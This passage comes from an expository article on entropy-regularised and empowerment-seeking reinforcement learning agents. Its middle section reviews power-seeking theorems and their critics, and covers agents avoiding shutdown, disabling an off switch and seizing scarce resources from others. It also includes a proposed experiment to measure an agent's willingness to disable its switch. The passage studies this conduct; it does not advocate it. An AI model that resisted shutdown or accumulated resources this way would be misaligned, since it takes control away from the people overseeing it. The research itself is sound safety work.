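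Calculating empowerment as if an agent chose all its actions in advance can also understate the agent's control. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random. The left button opens door 1 if the lamp is red and door 2 if it is green, and the right button does the reverse. An agent that sees the lamp can choose which door opens. If it must choose a button beforehand, each button opens each door half the time, so its empowerment over the doors is zero. Researchers call the first case closed-loop empowerment and the second open-loop empowerment. The original definition is open-loop.

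### Having options and using them

An empowerment-seeking agent need not behave randomly. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that the action distribution in the empowerment formula describes what the agent could do. The agent usually takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment.

Suppose an agent must enter one of the three states in the first table and then act once. An empowerment-seeking agent always enters the state with two actions and two outcomes. An agent that maximises undiscounted action entropy enters the states with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, then picks an action at random. The entropy-maximising agent gains entropy only by varying its choices, whereas the empowerment-seeking agent has no reason to use the options it acquires.

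*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "potential empowerment", the amount of control available in a state, from "effective empowerment", the amount that a particular set of skills actually exerts. A skill here is a policy that the agent selects at the start and then follows. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to a mountain peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment walks down a different trail for each skill.

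Many algorithms that learn skills without a reward signal maximise effective empowerment. Their behaviour varies between skills, so it looks more like that of an entropy-maximising agent, but the outcome of each skill should remain predictable.

Ji and colleagues also test an old conjecture that empowerment helps an agent prepare for tasks it does not yet know. They prove that states with high potential empowerment lie at the centre of large regions of reachable behaviour. In an MDP with finitely many states, empowerment also gives a lower bound on how much the agent can gain by adapting to an unknown reward, if the distribution of possible rewards has no preferred direction.

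The guarantee fails when states are continuous. A highly empowered state can then offer almost no benefit from adaptation, because mutual information depends on how many outcomes we can tell apart, not on how much their rewards differ. A machine that can place a pointer at any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre has an empowerment of 13.8 nats. If the reward changes gradually over several metres, this control barely affects it. Even with finitely many states, the guarantee can fail if some kinds of reward are more likely than others.

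### Small pushes with large effects

For a physical system, empowerment is closely related to instability. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines generalised empowerment as the largest mutual information between an agent's actions and the states it later observes. The agent acts for Tₐ steps, waits for ΔT steps, and then observes the system until step Tₑ, where all three times are adjustable. Ordinary empowerment is the case where the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state.

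They assume that the agent's actions are weak. Each later state then changes approximately in proportion to each earlier action, and a table of these proportions, the sensitivity matrix, describes the agent's influence. The capacity is

C = max ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

where ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds in one independent direction and σᵢ is the power that the agent devotes to that direction. The total power is fixed. States where the dynamics amplify the agent's pushes therefore have high empowerment.

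An upright pendulum is in such a state. A slight push to a one-metre pendulum changes its angle half a second later about 2.3 times as much when it is upright as when it is hanging down. Gravity amplifies the push near the top and pulls the pendulum back near the bottom.

Tiomkin and colleagues simulated an agent with limited strength that always chose the push leading to higher empowerment. It swung a hanging pendulum up in about 13 seconds and then held it upright with very small pushes. The method also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum whose only motor was at the middle joint.

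Generalised empowerment has another special case, in which the agent chooses only the first kick and then observes the whole path. Tiomkin and colleagues call this a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. Unlike the original, it subtracts the path entropy that comes from later random kicks, so the remainder depends on how much the agent's own kick changes the path.

This partly avoids Kappen's objection that the original force should be zero, but it relies on imperfect observation. If we could observe every state exactly, the state immediately after the kick would already contain everything the path could reveal about the kick. With equally strong controls and noise everywhere, the kicked version would again be the same in every state. Tiomkin and colleagues include observation noise and describe it as essential for comparing the empowerment of different states.

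### Replacing the entropy bonus with an empowerment bonus

We can also write the mutual information between an action and its outcome as

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

The first term is action entropy. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the agent's action after we see the outcome. Subtracting it removes the part of action entropy that comes from duplicate buttons.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, use this relationship to combine empowerment with reward. With the weight on reward set to 1, their agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

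r(s, a) + α ln( p(a|s′, s) / π(a|s) )

where p(a|s′, s) is the probability that action a caused the move from s to s′. If the outcome always identifies the action, this probability is 1 and the bonus is the ordinary entropy bonus. If the outcome reveals nothing, p equals π and the bonus is zero. In the earlier stopping example, continuing to press four disconnected buttons was worth 13.7 to an agent with an entropy bonus. With this bonus it is worth nothing.

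Replacing p with a uniform distribution gives the standard entropy-regularised objective, up to the constant ln|A|. Leibfried and colleagues prove that their objective also has unique optimal values and that value iteration finds them. Each update requires running a Blahut–Arimoto procedure, because p depends on the policy and the best policy depends on p.

This objective sums one-step empowerment along the path, which differs from empowerment over many steps. In a deterministic world without rewards or discounting, it counts the distinct routes in the grid example (the middle row of the table). It therefore ignores duplicate buttons but counts two routes to the same square separately.

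Leibfried and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated robots, one with the combined objective and one that added a learned empowerment reward to SAC. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The combined objective also sped up early learning for a four-legged robot, and the added reward helped SAC with a hopping robot and a humanoid. But neither method consistently beat ordinary SAC. Leibfried and colleagues point out that the two incentives can conflict, because a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment.

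### Is everything constrained entropy maximisation?

Kiefer argues that empowerment, MOP and active inference are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a built-in distribution of preferred outcomes and chooses actions that it expects to fulfil them. The quantity it minimises, expected free energy, has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

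Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the true state.

In Kiefer's account, an empowerment-seeking agent maximises the variety of its observations under the constraint that its actions control them. Active inference adds the constraint that the outcomes match the agent's preferences. Kiefer cites a proof that empowerment is a special case of active inference when every policy is equally risky. MOP has the implicit constraint that the agent must continue to exist.

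MOP can also roughly approximate empowerment if β is negative, because the agent then values varied actions with predictable results. Kiefer regards this as a departure from the spirit of MOP. At α = 1 and β = −1, the three states in the first table score 1.39, 0.69 and −1.39. Subtracting H(S′|A) penalises random outcomes, but four useless buttons still score higher than two useful ones. To avoid rewarding extra actions that have the same effect, the objective would have to subtract H(A|S′).

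The common description therefore leaves most of the behaviour undetermined. If an active inference agent has no preference among outcomes, reducing its risk means making the next state less predictable. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version applies this calculation to each action separately, so the risk term would favour the state with one action and four random outcomes, where the agent has no control.

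### Comparing the agents

Researchers have compared how these agents behave in a few small simulations. In an early version of the MOP paper, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz et al., 2022), an empowerment-seeking agent with a three-step horizon made constant small corrections to keep the pole on its cart close to upright, while the MOP agent made its pole dance. In a grid world, the empowerment-seeking agent and an active inference agent both stayed in a limited part of the arena.

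Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, conclude that empowerment favours unstable equilibria, which agrees with the sensitivity analysis of Tiomkin and colleagues. They also report that empowerment and active inference lead to a small repertoire of behaviour, while MOP agents keep varying their behaviour.

Kiefer objected that these tests let the agents observe everything, so the ambiguity term in active inference had no effect. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed this with their two-source grid, where the food was hidden. The active inference agent had no preference among locations or energy levels, except for a strong aversion to running out of energy. It chose actions using a softmax over expected free energy, with an adjustable inverse temperature, d.

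At d = 0.8, the active inference agent had about the same policy entropy and lifespan as the MOP agent, but used the space differently.

| Behaviour | MOP | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

Two policies can therefore be equally random at each step and still cover the space very differently. One reason may be how the agents value the future. The MOP agent's values include the entropy of its later choices. The active inference agent also chooses randomly, but its values average the expected free energy of its actions and include no term for later action entropy, much as in Boltzmann exploration.

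The comparison also depends on the penalty for dying. The active inference agent's stated preferences implied a penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 because it allowed the agent both to survive and to explore. Many versions of the agent preferred to starve when there was no penalty. With the full penalty, the agent lived much longer but became almost deterministic and used less of the grid.

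A less random active inference agent survived well even with the lower penalty. Average lifespan rose from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10. At that higher setting, the agent spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source. We could judge this better or worse than the MOP agent's behaviour, depending on whether we value lifespan or variety more.

The empowerment-seeking agent also stayed near one food source, but it could look only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant comparing about 9.8 million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125. Empowerment has no recursion like the soft Bellman equation, so the program could not reuse results from neighbouring states. The test is therefore better evidence about empowerment with a short horizon than about empowerment in general.

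Moreno-Bote, who helped develop MOP, is an author of all three comparisons. They use small worlds and mostly measure variety of movement, which MOP is designed to produce. When they test empowerment, they also compare MOP's randomised policy with a deterministic one, so some of the difference would probably disappear if the empowerment-seeking agent randomised among nearly equal options.

In other work, empowerment-seeking agents have behaved in more varied ways. Salge and colleagues placed such agents in a three-dimensional world of blocks, where the agents rearranged their surroundings to suit what their bodies could do and to protect themselves from hazards. The program estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, so the agents adapted to the same world in different ways.

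### Passing up information

An agent can maximise either objective and still choose not to learn something important about its world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but switches off a display. Play leaves the display on and lets the agent control one of its digits by pressing buttons.

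Observations alternate between the display and the alarm. While the display is on, the agent has one bit of empowerment over each display observation and none over the alarm. If it chooses inspection with probability s, its average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, which is highest at s = 0. Every policy that maximises empowerment therefore skips the inspection.

Inspection gives the agent strictly more evidence than watching the display. The agent already knows the rule that governs the display, so after an inspection it could simulate everything the display would have shown. An agent that skips the inspection cannot make up for it by waiting, because an alarm that has been silent for any finite time may ring later or never.

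MOP also fails this test in a separate example with five states and equal weights on action and transition entropy. One action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the world works, but among policies that depend only on the current state, every optimal one takes that action with probability one third.

Such agents still seek information when it helps them survive or gives them more options later, as the MOP agent did in the grid with hidden food.

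## Do entropy-regularised agents seek power?

"Seeking power" can mean several things. An agent may gain options because they would help it earn most kinds of reward. It may gain options because its objective rewards entropy, even if the options have no other use. Or it may take resources or control away from others. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and only the second requires an entropy term in the objective.

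### Options that serve most rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward any policy can collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent receives it whatever it does. The factor in front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

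Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its POWER is ½, the average reward. An agent that can stay in either of two states, or move between them, picks the better one, and its POWER is ⅔. With n such states, POWER is n/(n + 1). Restrictions on movement lower POWER. For example, if the agent can stay in one state but must leave the other after every visit, its POWER in the first state is 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

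The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue to one of two other final states, and the three states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and continuing is best in the other four.

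More generally, suppose a "wide" action leads to futures that include a relabelled copy of every future possible after a "narrow" action, and the agent can't reach either set of futures in any other way. Then, for any reward function and discount factor, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the wide action as favour the narrow one.

Few environments have this exact symmetry, but a related theorem about agents that maximise average reward per step is easier to apply. It shows that such agents tend not to settle permanently in any given state when they could settle in others. They may still pass through that state, but an agent can't leave shutdown, so most reassignments make it optimal to avoid shutdown altogether.

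An optimal agent doesn't always choose the action that leads to more POWER. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the first action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and the second to a state with a POWER of ⅔. The second action is still optimal with probability ⅔, because going through the higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions.

The agents in these theorems gain options only as a means to reward, so removing an entropy bonus from an agent's objective would not remove this reason to avoid shutdown.

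### Does the result extend to softmax choosers?

Real agents are rarely optimal, and an entropy-regularised agent randomises its choices by design. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision rule is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first, swapping the utilities of some outcomes makes it favour the second.

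The example comes from Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of survival under four decision rules, and each column covers two of the six possible orders.

| Decision rule | Ghost worth 0 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
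| Softmax over outcomes, temperature 1 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The softmax favours survival in four of the six orders, as do the optimal rule and the rule that minimises utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the pattern holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

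The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes and does not require the agent to plan for power. At a temperature of 100, the softmax agent survives 65 per cent of the time even when death has the highest utility, because an almost random choice among three outcomes avoids the ghost about two thirds of the time.

The softmax in this theorem applies once, to complete outcomes, whereas the standard entropy-regularised agent chooses step by step. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the standard agent follows each action sequence with probability proportional to exp(R/α), so the two give the same outcome probabilities if exactly one sequence leads to each outcome. The probabilities can differ when more sequences lead to some outcomes than to others.

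Suppose 100 action sequences lead to the ghost and one leads to each fruit. When α = 2 and the ghost is worth 5, an agent that chooses step by step survives with probability 0.11, while one that applies a single softmax over outcomes survives with probability 0.92. The step-by-step agent now favours death in four of the six orders. Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

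"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that better training makes agents more retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the older algorithm DQN explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms can't make it go and collect them. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to collect whichever items give the most reward. An entropy bonus often improves exploration, so it might indirectly strengthen reward-driven power-seeking, even if it appears only in the training loss.

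### What do the theorems show about real agents?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these results give little support to the prediction that AI systems will disempower humanity. Showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money is useful for many purposes, but someone who also values fairness and other people's welfare won't rob a bank to get it.

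Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to counting reassignments of reward. A person might help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reassignments of moral value among these four acts make helping her the wrong choice, but this doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to harm her. Thorstad calls such counts "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has. The count would matter only if small changes in design or training could easily have scrambled those values.

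Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In another objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move around forever but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering it. Either we can solve the shutdown problem by offering agents Dreamland, or agents will see that its states are much the same. In the second case, the original count is weaker evidence too, because it depends on how finely we divide the alternatives to shutdown into states.

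Suppose there are four ordinary final states and 99 in Dreamland. If each has an independent random reward, the best state is in Dreamland 96 per cent of the time. If all the states in Dreamland share a single reward, this falls to 20 per cent. Using the theorem to make a prediction therefore requires a reason to think that the agent values the states differently.

An agent whose return includes absolute action entropy would be drawn to Dreamland even if all of Dreamland's states were equally dull. If Dreamland offers 100 moves at every step and the outside world offers four, choosing at random is worth 4.61α per step inside and 1.39α outside. Thorstad's thought experiment is therefore a practical fix for an agent that seeks only action entropy, but for a reward-maximising agent it reveals a hidden assumption.

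Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. Existing language models can make humanlike moral judgements. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it answered that it would not.

Turner (2022) had already replied, in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that an AI may know what people want without acting on it. That is possible, and one model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act while pursuing a task. But the possibility alone doesn't show that advanced agents will lack moral motivation, and the theorems don't cover whether they will.

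Krakovna and Kramár (2023) try to narrow the gap between the theorems and real agents. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, they apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem but count only the reassigned rewards that belong to an allowed set. If that set contains only goals that fit the agent's training, the count describes a more realistic range of agents. The count still gives every goal in the set equal weight, however likely training is to produce it.

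Tarsney (2025) replies to Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using decision trees in which an agent can have any preferences over a finite set of final outcomes, so its goal need not be a discounted sum of rewards. In this setting, Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a law degree and a medical degree open different careers, and neither gives more power for every purpose.

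The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An option that let the agent bring about any outcome would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent wanted. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and does not defend the full argument that such agents would be catastrophically dangerous. Thorstad's objections therefore limit what can be predicted from the theorems about particular AI systems, but they don't refute the idea that power is often useful.

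### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

An agent might also seek options without expecting them to bring any reward. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that even an ideal reward-maximising agent has this intrinsic motive.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable environment, updates the weight it gives to each one as it gains experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A later version called Self-AIXI replaces exhaustive planning with learning. It predicts its own actions using a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and chooses the action that would have the highest value if it then behaved as predicted.

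The argument relies on a standard method of estimating empowerment. Suppose a program observes an outcome and has to infer which actions caused it. Let p be the correct probability distribution over those actions and q the program's approximation. Then

estimate = mutual information − D(p‖q)

where D is the KL divergence, averaged over outcomes. Researchers call the highest value of this estimate variational empowerment. For a given way of choosing actions, the estimate can't exceed the true mutual information, and a more accurate q brings it closer.

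This identity is sound, but Hayashi and Takahashi then stipulate that p equals the optimal policy π* and q equals the mixture ζ, although the quantities are different. A policy gives an action's probability before the outcome, whereas p gives it afterwards. If each of two buttons opens a different door, an agent's policy might be to press each button half the time, but once a door has opened, the probability that the agent pressed the matching button is 1. If the two distributions were the same for a single action, the outcome would carry no information about the action, and empowerment would be zero.

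Hayashi and Takahashi argue that learning brings ζ closer to π*, which shrinks the KL term and so maximises variational empowerment. Earlier work proved that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches that of the optimal policy. The policies themselves may still differ, since different policies can earn the same reward.

Even if the policies did become the same, a smaller KL term would only make the estimate more accurate, not give the agent more control. Suppose an agent earns the most reward by staying in a room where its actions have no effect. As it learns to stay there, ζ approaches π* and the KL term vanishes, but the agent's empowerment is zero. The title's claim therefore does not follow from the proof.

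Hayashi and Takahashi also add a KL-type term to Self-AIXI itself. Their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) − λ ln( π*(a)/ζ(a) )

and setting λ to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI. They intend this term to move the agent towards π*, but with a positive λ it does the reverse. If π* takes an action 90 per cent of the time and ζ takes it 50 per cent of the time, that action loses 0.59λ, while the only alternative gains 1.61λ. Their appendix makes λ negative at one point, which would correct the direction.

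The paper's more modest point is correct. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus will prefer the one where it has more control. But this follows from the bonus and has nothing to do with AIXI.

An entropy bonus can also give an agent an intrinsic reason to gain options, as the stopping example showed, but those options need not give it power. Suppose one state has four buttons that do nothing, and another has two buttons that let the agent choose freely between two states. Action entropy ranks the first state higher, but with independent random rewards, the first state's POWER is ½, the same as for shutdown, and the second's is ⅔.

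### When does one agent's gain cost others?

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. In their model, other agents are part of the environment.

Gaining options need not harm anyone. Someone who builds a bridge, for example, gives people on both sides of the river more places to go. An agent rewarded for unpredictable surroundings may even give others more freedom, as the MOP agent did when it let its pet through the fence. Turner and colleagues also cite games in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment acted against them, while agents that maximised it were helpful. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment is not trying to raise or lower anyone else's,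 so its effect on people depends on the situation.

Conflict becomes likely when the options depend on something scarce. Suppose an agent and its neighbour have five plots of land each, and every plot is a state with an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The agent and its neighbour then each have a POWER of 0.83. If the agent takes four of its neighbour's plots, its own POWER rises to 0.90 and the neighbour's falls to 0.50.

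The agent has little to gain, and POWER can't exceed 1 in this example however much land it takes, but action entropy has no such limit. If moving to each plot is a separate action, nine plots allow 0.59 more nats per step than five. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent whose return includes that entropy would accept a one-off loss of up to 5.8 in reward to take the four plots. Going from 99 plots to 999 would raise its POWER only from 0.990 to 0.999, but would add 2.3 nats per step. An absolute entropy bonus could therefore make an agent keep acquiring resources long after they had stopped being much use for earning reward.

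Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) model an agent that can take resources. Their agent divides the universe into regions and maximises the sum of its utilities across them. Thorstad explains that the agent will strip a region it doesn't care about if this yields a net gain in resources it can use elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's condition can change the agent's utility by at most c, it will still take the resources when it can gain more than c by doing so.

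Thorstad replies that this isn't surprising, because the result depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. With a large enough weight, the agent would move resources into that region instead. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

To conclude that an agent will harm people by seeking options, we need further assumptions:

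1. Its options depend on something scarce that people also need or want to control.
2. Taking this costs the agent less than trading, sharing or producing more.
3. Its goals give too little weight to the people who would lose.
4. It is capable enough to overcome their resistance.

Turner's thesis makes two of these assumptions explicit by predicting competition if people misspecify an agent's objectives and resources are limited. Tarsney adds that the risk is catastrophic only if developers cannot confidently rule out the tendency before they deploy the agent, and only if the agent's success would be catastrophic. The agent might take control from humanity, achieve a final goal that is disastrous for people, or use disastrous means to gain power.

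Predicting that an agent will avoid shutdown requires fewer assumptions than predicting that it will compete with people for resources in general. The ability to switch an agent off is a form of control, so an agent that disables the switch takes that control away from people even if it wants nothing else they have.

### Testing for power-seeking

The closest experimental evidence concerns survival. Yu and colleagues' robot prolonged its episodes while it was receiving an entropy bonus, and MOP agents found food to stay alive. But no operator tried to shut these agents down, and no other agent needed their food. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and Turner and colleagues' results are mathematical.

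A simple model gives a testable prediction. Suppose an agent has four available actions at every step and receives no reward, and its operators have a 1 per cent chance of switching it off after each step. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, its future entropy is worth 7.0 in reward, or 13.9 if it disables the off switch. It should be willing to give up as much as 6.9 in reward to disable the switch, and twice as much if we double α. KL regularisation towards a uniform policy, or entropy only in the training loss, would not give it this incentive.

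An experiment could vary α in each of these versions and measure how much reward the agent gives up to keep running. It would also need a comparison agent with no entropy term, because an agent may avoid shutdown only to earn more reward. Counting how often the agent disables the switch would not be enough, because a higher α also makes it press buttons at random.

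## What does randomness gain and cost in control tasks?

Engineers who add an entropy bonus to a robot's objective usually want it to learn faster and cope with surprises, not to gain options. The bonus provably helps with some kinds of surprise, but it can make the best policy avoid tasks that need precise movements.

### Looking for a cookie in two jars

A random policy can be the best one when the agent doesn't know its goal. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) imagine a cookie hidden in one of two jars. The agent looks in one jar per attempt and repeats the same policy until it finds the cookie. If the agent picks the correct jar with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average.

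Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9. An agent that always looks left never finds it in the other 10 per cent of cases, so its average number of attempts is infinite. Looking left 90 per cent of the time takes 2 attempts on average. Looking left 75 per cent of the time takes 1.6, which is the minimum. In general, the best policy picks each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. The softmax policy at a temperature of 1 does this if the reward for each option is half the logarithm of that chance.

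The result extends to longer tasks, as long as some policy can produce the required path probabilities. But it assumes that the agent doesn't learn from failed attempts. An agent that remembered them would look left, then right, and need only 1.1 attempts on average.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

Random policies are also harder for an opponent to exploit, as in matching pennies. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) works out which changes to the rewards an entropy bonus protects against.

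In one of their examples, an agent chooses between actions worth 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary sees the agent's policy and then cuts the reward for each action a by c(a), where a negative cut is a raise. The cuts must satisfy

Σₐ exp( c(a) ) ≤ 2

This limit just allows the adversary to leave both rewards alone. To cut one reward, the adversary has to raise the other.

If the agent always takes the first action, raising the other reward doesn't help it, and the adversary can reduce its reward to almost 1.31. The softmax policy at α = 1 takes the first action 73 per cent of the time. The most harmful cuts then make both actions worth 1.62, so the agent gets 1.62 whichever it takes. With the original rewards, the softmax policy averages 1.73, compared with 2 for always taking the first action. It therefore loses 0.27 with the original rewards and gains 0.31 in the worst case.

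With |A| actions and a limit of |A| in place of 2, the worst-case average reward is

E[r] + H(π) − ln|A|

The last term is constant, so the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises worst-case reward. At temperature α, the same result holds for reward cuts α times as large.

### An adversary who changes the dynamics

The 2021 paper extends this argument to changes in how the environment responds to actions. On a logarithmic scale, halving the probability of a good transition is like cutting its reward by ln 2, so a limit on reward cuts becomes a limit on changes to the transition probabilities. For a system with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the permitted changes include doubling the noise variance while shifting each next state by a limited amount.

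This result applies to a different reward from the one the user cares about. To do well on a positive reward r over T steps, the agent must train on

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(S′|s, a)

The logarithm makes the agent cautious about low rewards. The second term is the entropy of state transitions, which the agent can ignore only if the environment is equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine say that an agent trained on r does not have this guarantee for r. They prove only a lower bound on worst-case performance and don't know whether the guarantee covers the sets of disturbances that control engineers normally use.

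### New obstacles and moved targets

The 2021 paper compared soft actor-critic (SAC) with TD3, a similar algorithm that learns a deterministic policy. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. TD3 had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while SAC had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

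In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Agents trained with and without entropy regularisation both succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised agent still succeeded, and neither could cope with larger shifts. In the puck task, when the researchers knocked the puck aside mid-episode, only the agent with the highest temperature coped with the larger disturbances. This fits the theory, in which a higher temperature lets an agent handle larger changes.

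Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO controllers for two chaotic systems at five entropy levels, then added noise to the controllers' observations. Some entropy made the controllers more robust in both systems. In one system, robustness kept improving as entropy increased, but in the other it got worse at the highest level. The entropy weight fell to zero after the first quarter of training, so the final objective was reward alone. The benefit must have come from how the early randomness affected learning, which the 2021 theorems don't cover.

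*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains agents to make their action sequences easy to predict. It reports that these agents coped better than its comparison methods with changes in body mass and with noisy actions and observations. Randomness is therefore not the only way to make a controller robust. Knowing several routes helps when one is blocked, but smooth, regular movements may be better when the sensors or motors are unreliable.

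### A good branch that needs precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how the same bonus can lead an agent to the wrong choice. In its two-step toy problem, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 at each step. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

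An ordinary agent goes to the good state and picks 0. For an agent with an entropy bonus, the soft value of each state is a log-sum-exp, with an integral in place of the sum. At α = 1 these values are

V(good) = ln( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.609

V(bad) = ln( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.307

The good state earns 2 more in reward. But the agent has to stay within a tenth of the range there, which lowers its entropy by ln 10 = 2.30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two branches are worth −0.603 and −0.304 at the first step. The softmax policy therefore chooses the bad branch with probability

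1 / (1 + e^(−0.299)) = 57.4 per cent

and earns −0.15 on average, when it could have earned 1.

The agent prefers the bad branch at any temperature α above 2/ln 10 (about 0.87). At α = 0.2, it would choose that branch only about once in 2,000 attempts. But Zhang and colleagues point out that scaling the rewards in proportion to α always restores the wrong preference, so the problem can return at any temperature.

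This differs from the preference for states with many options, because both states offer the same range of actions. KL regularisation towards a uniform default policy removes that preference, but here it subtracts ln 2 from both values and leaves the tilt at 57.4 per cent. The agent does better when entropy is used only in the policy update, choosing the good branch 88 per cent of the time.

### From a slight tilt to near-commitment

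SAC normally uses a Gaussian policy, a bell curve squashed to fit the range of actions. In the toy problem, this makes the mistake worse in two ways.

A Gaussian policy fits the narrow target badly. The ideal policy in the good state is flat across the target and almost zero outside it. A Gaussian has tails, so it has to be much narrower than the target to avoid the penalty of −20. The trained policy had a standard deviation of 0.027, which gives an entropy of about −2.2, compared with −1.6 for the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, under the trained policies, the good branch was worth −1.70 at the first step and the bad branch −0.49. A softmax over those values would choose the bad branch 77 per cent of the time.

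Second, a Gaussian has only one peak, so its centre has to be on one side. SAC put it in the middle of the half that leads to the bad state, and almost all the agent's paths ended there. With a wide Gaussian at the same centre, the agent could still go the other way sometimes. But Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that researchers often test a trained agent without its randomness. An agent that always takes the central action goes to the bad state every time, however slight the original bias was.

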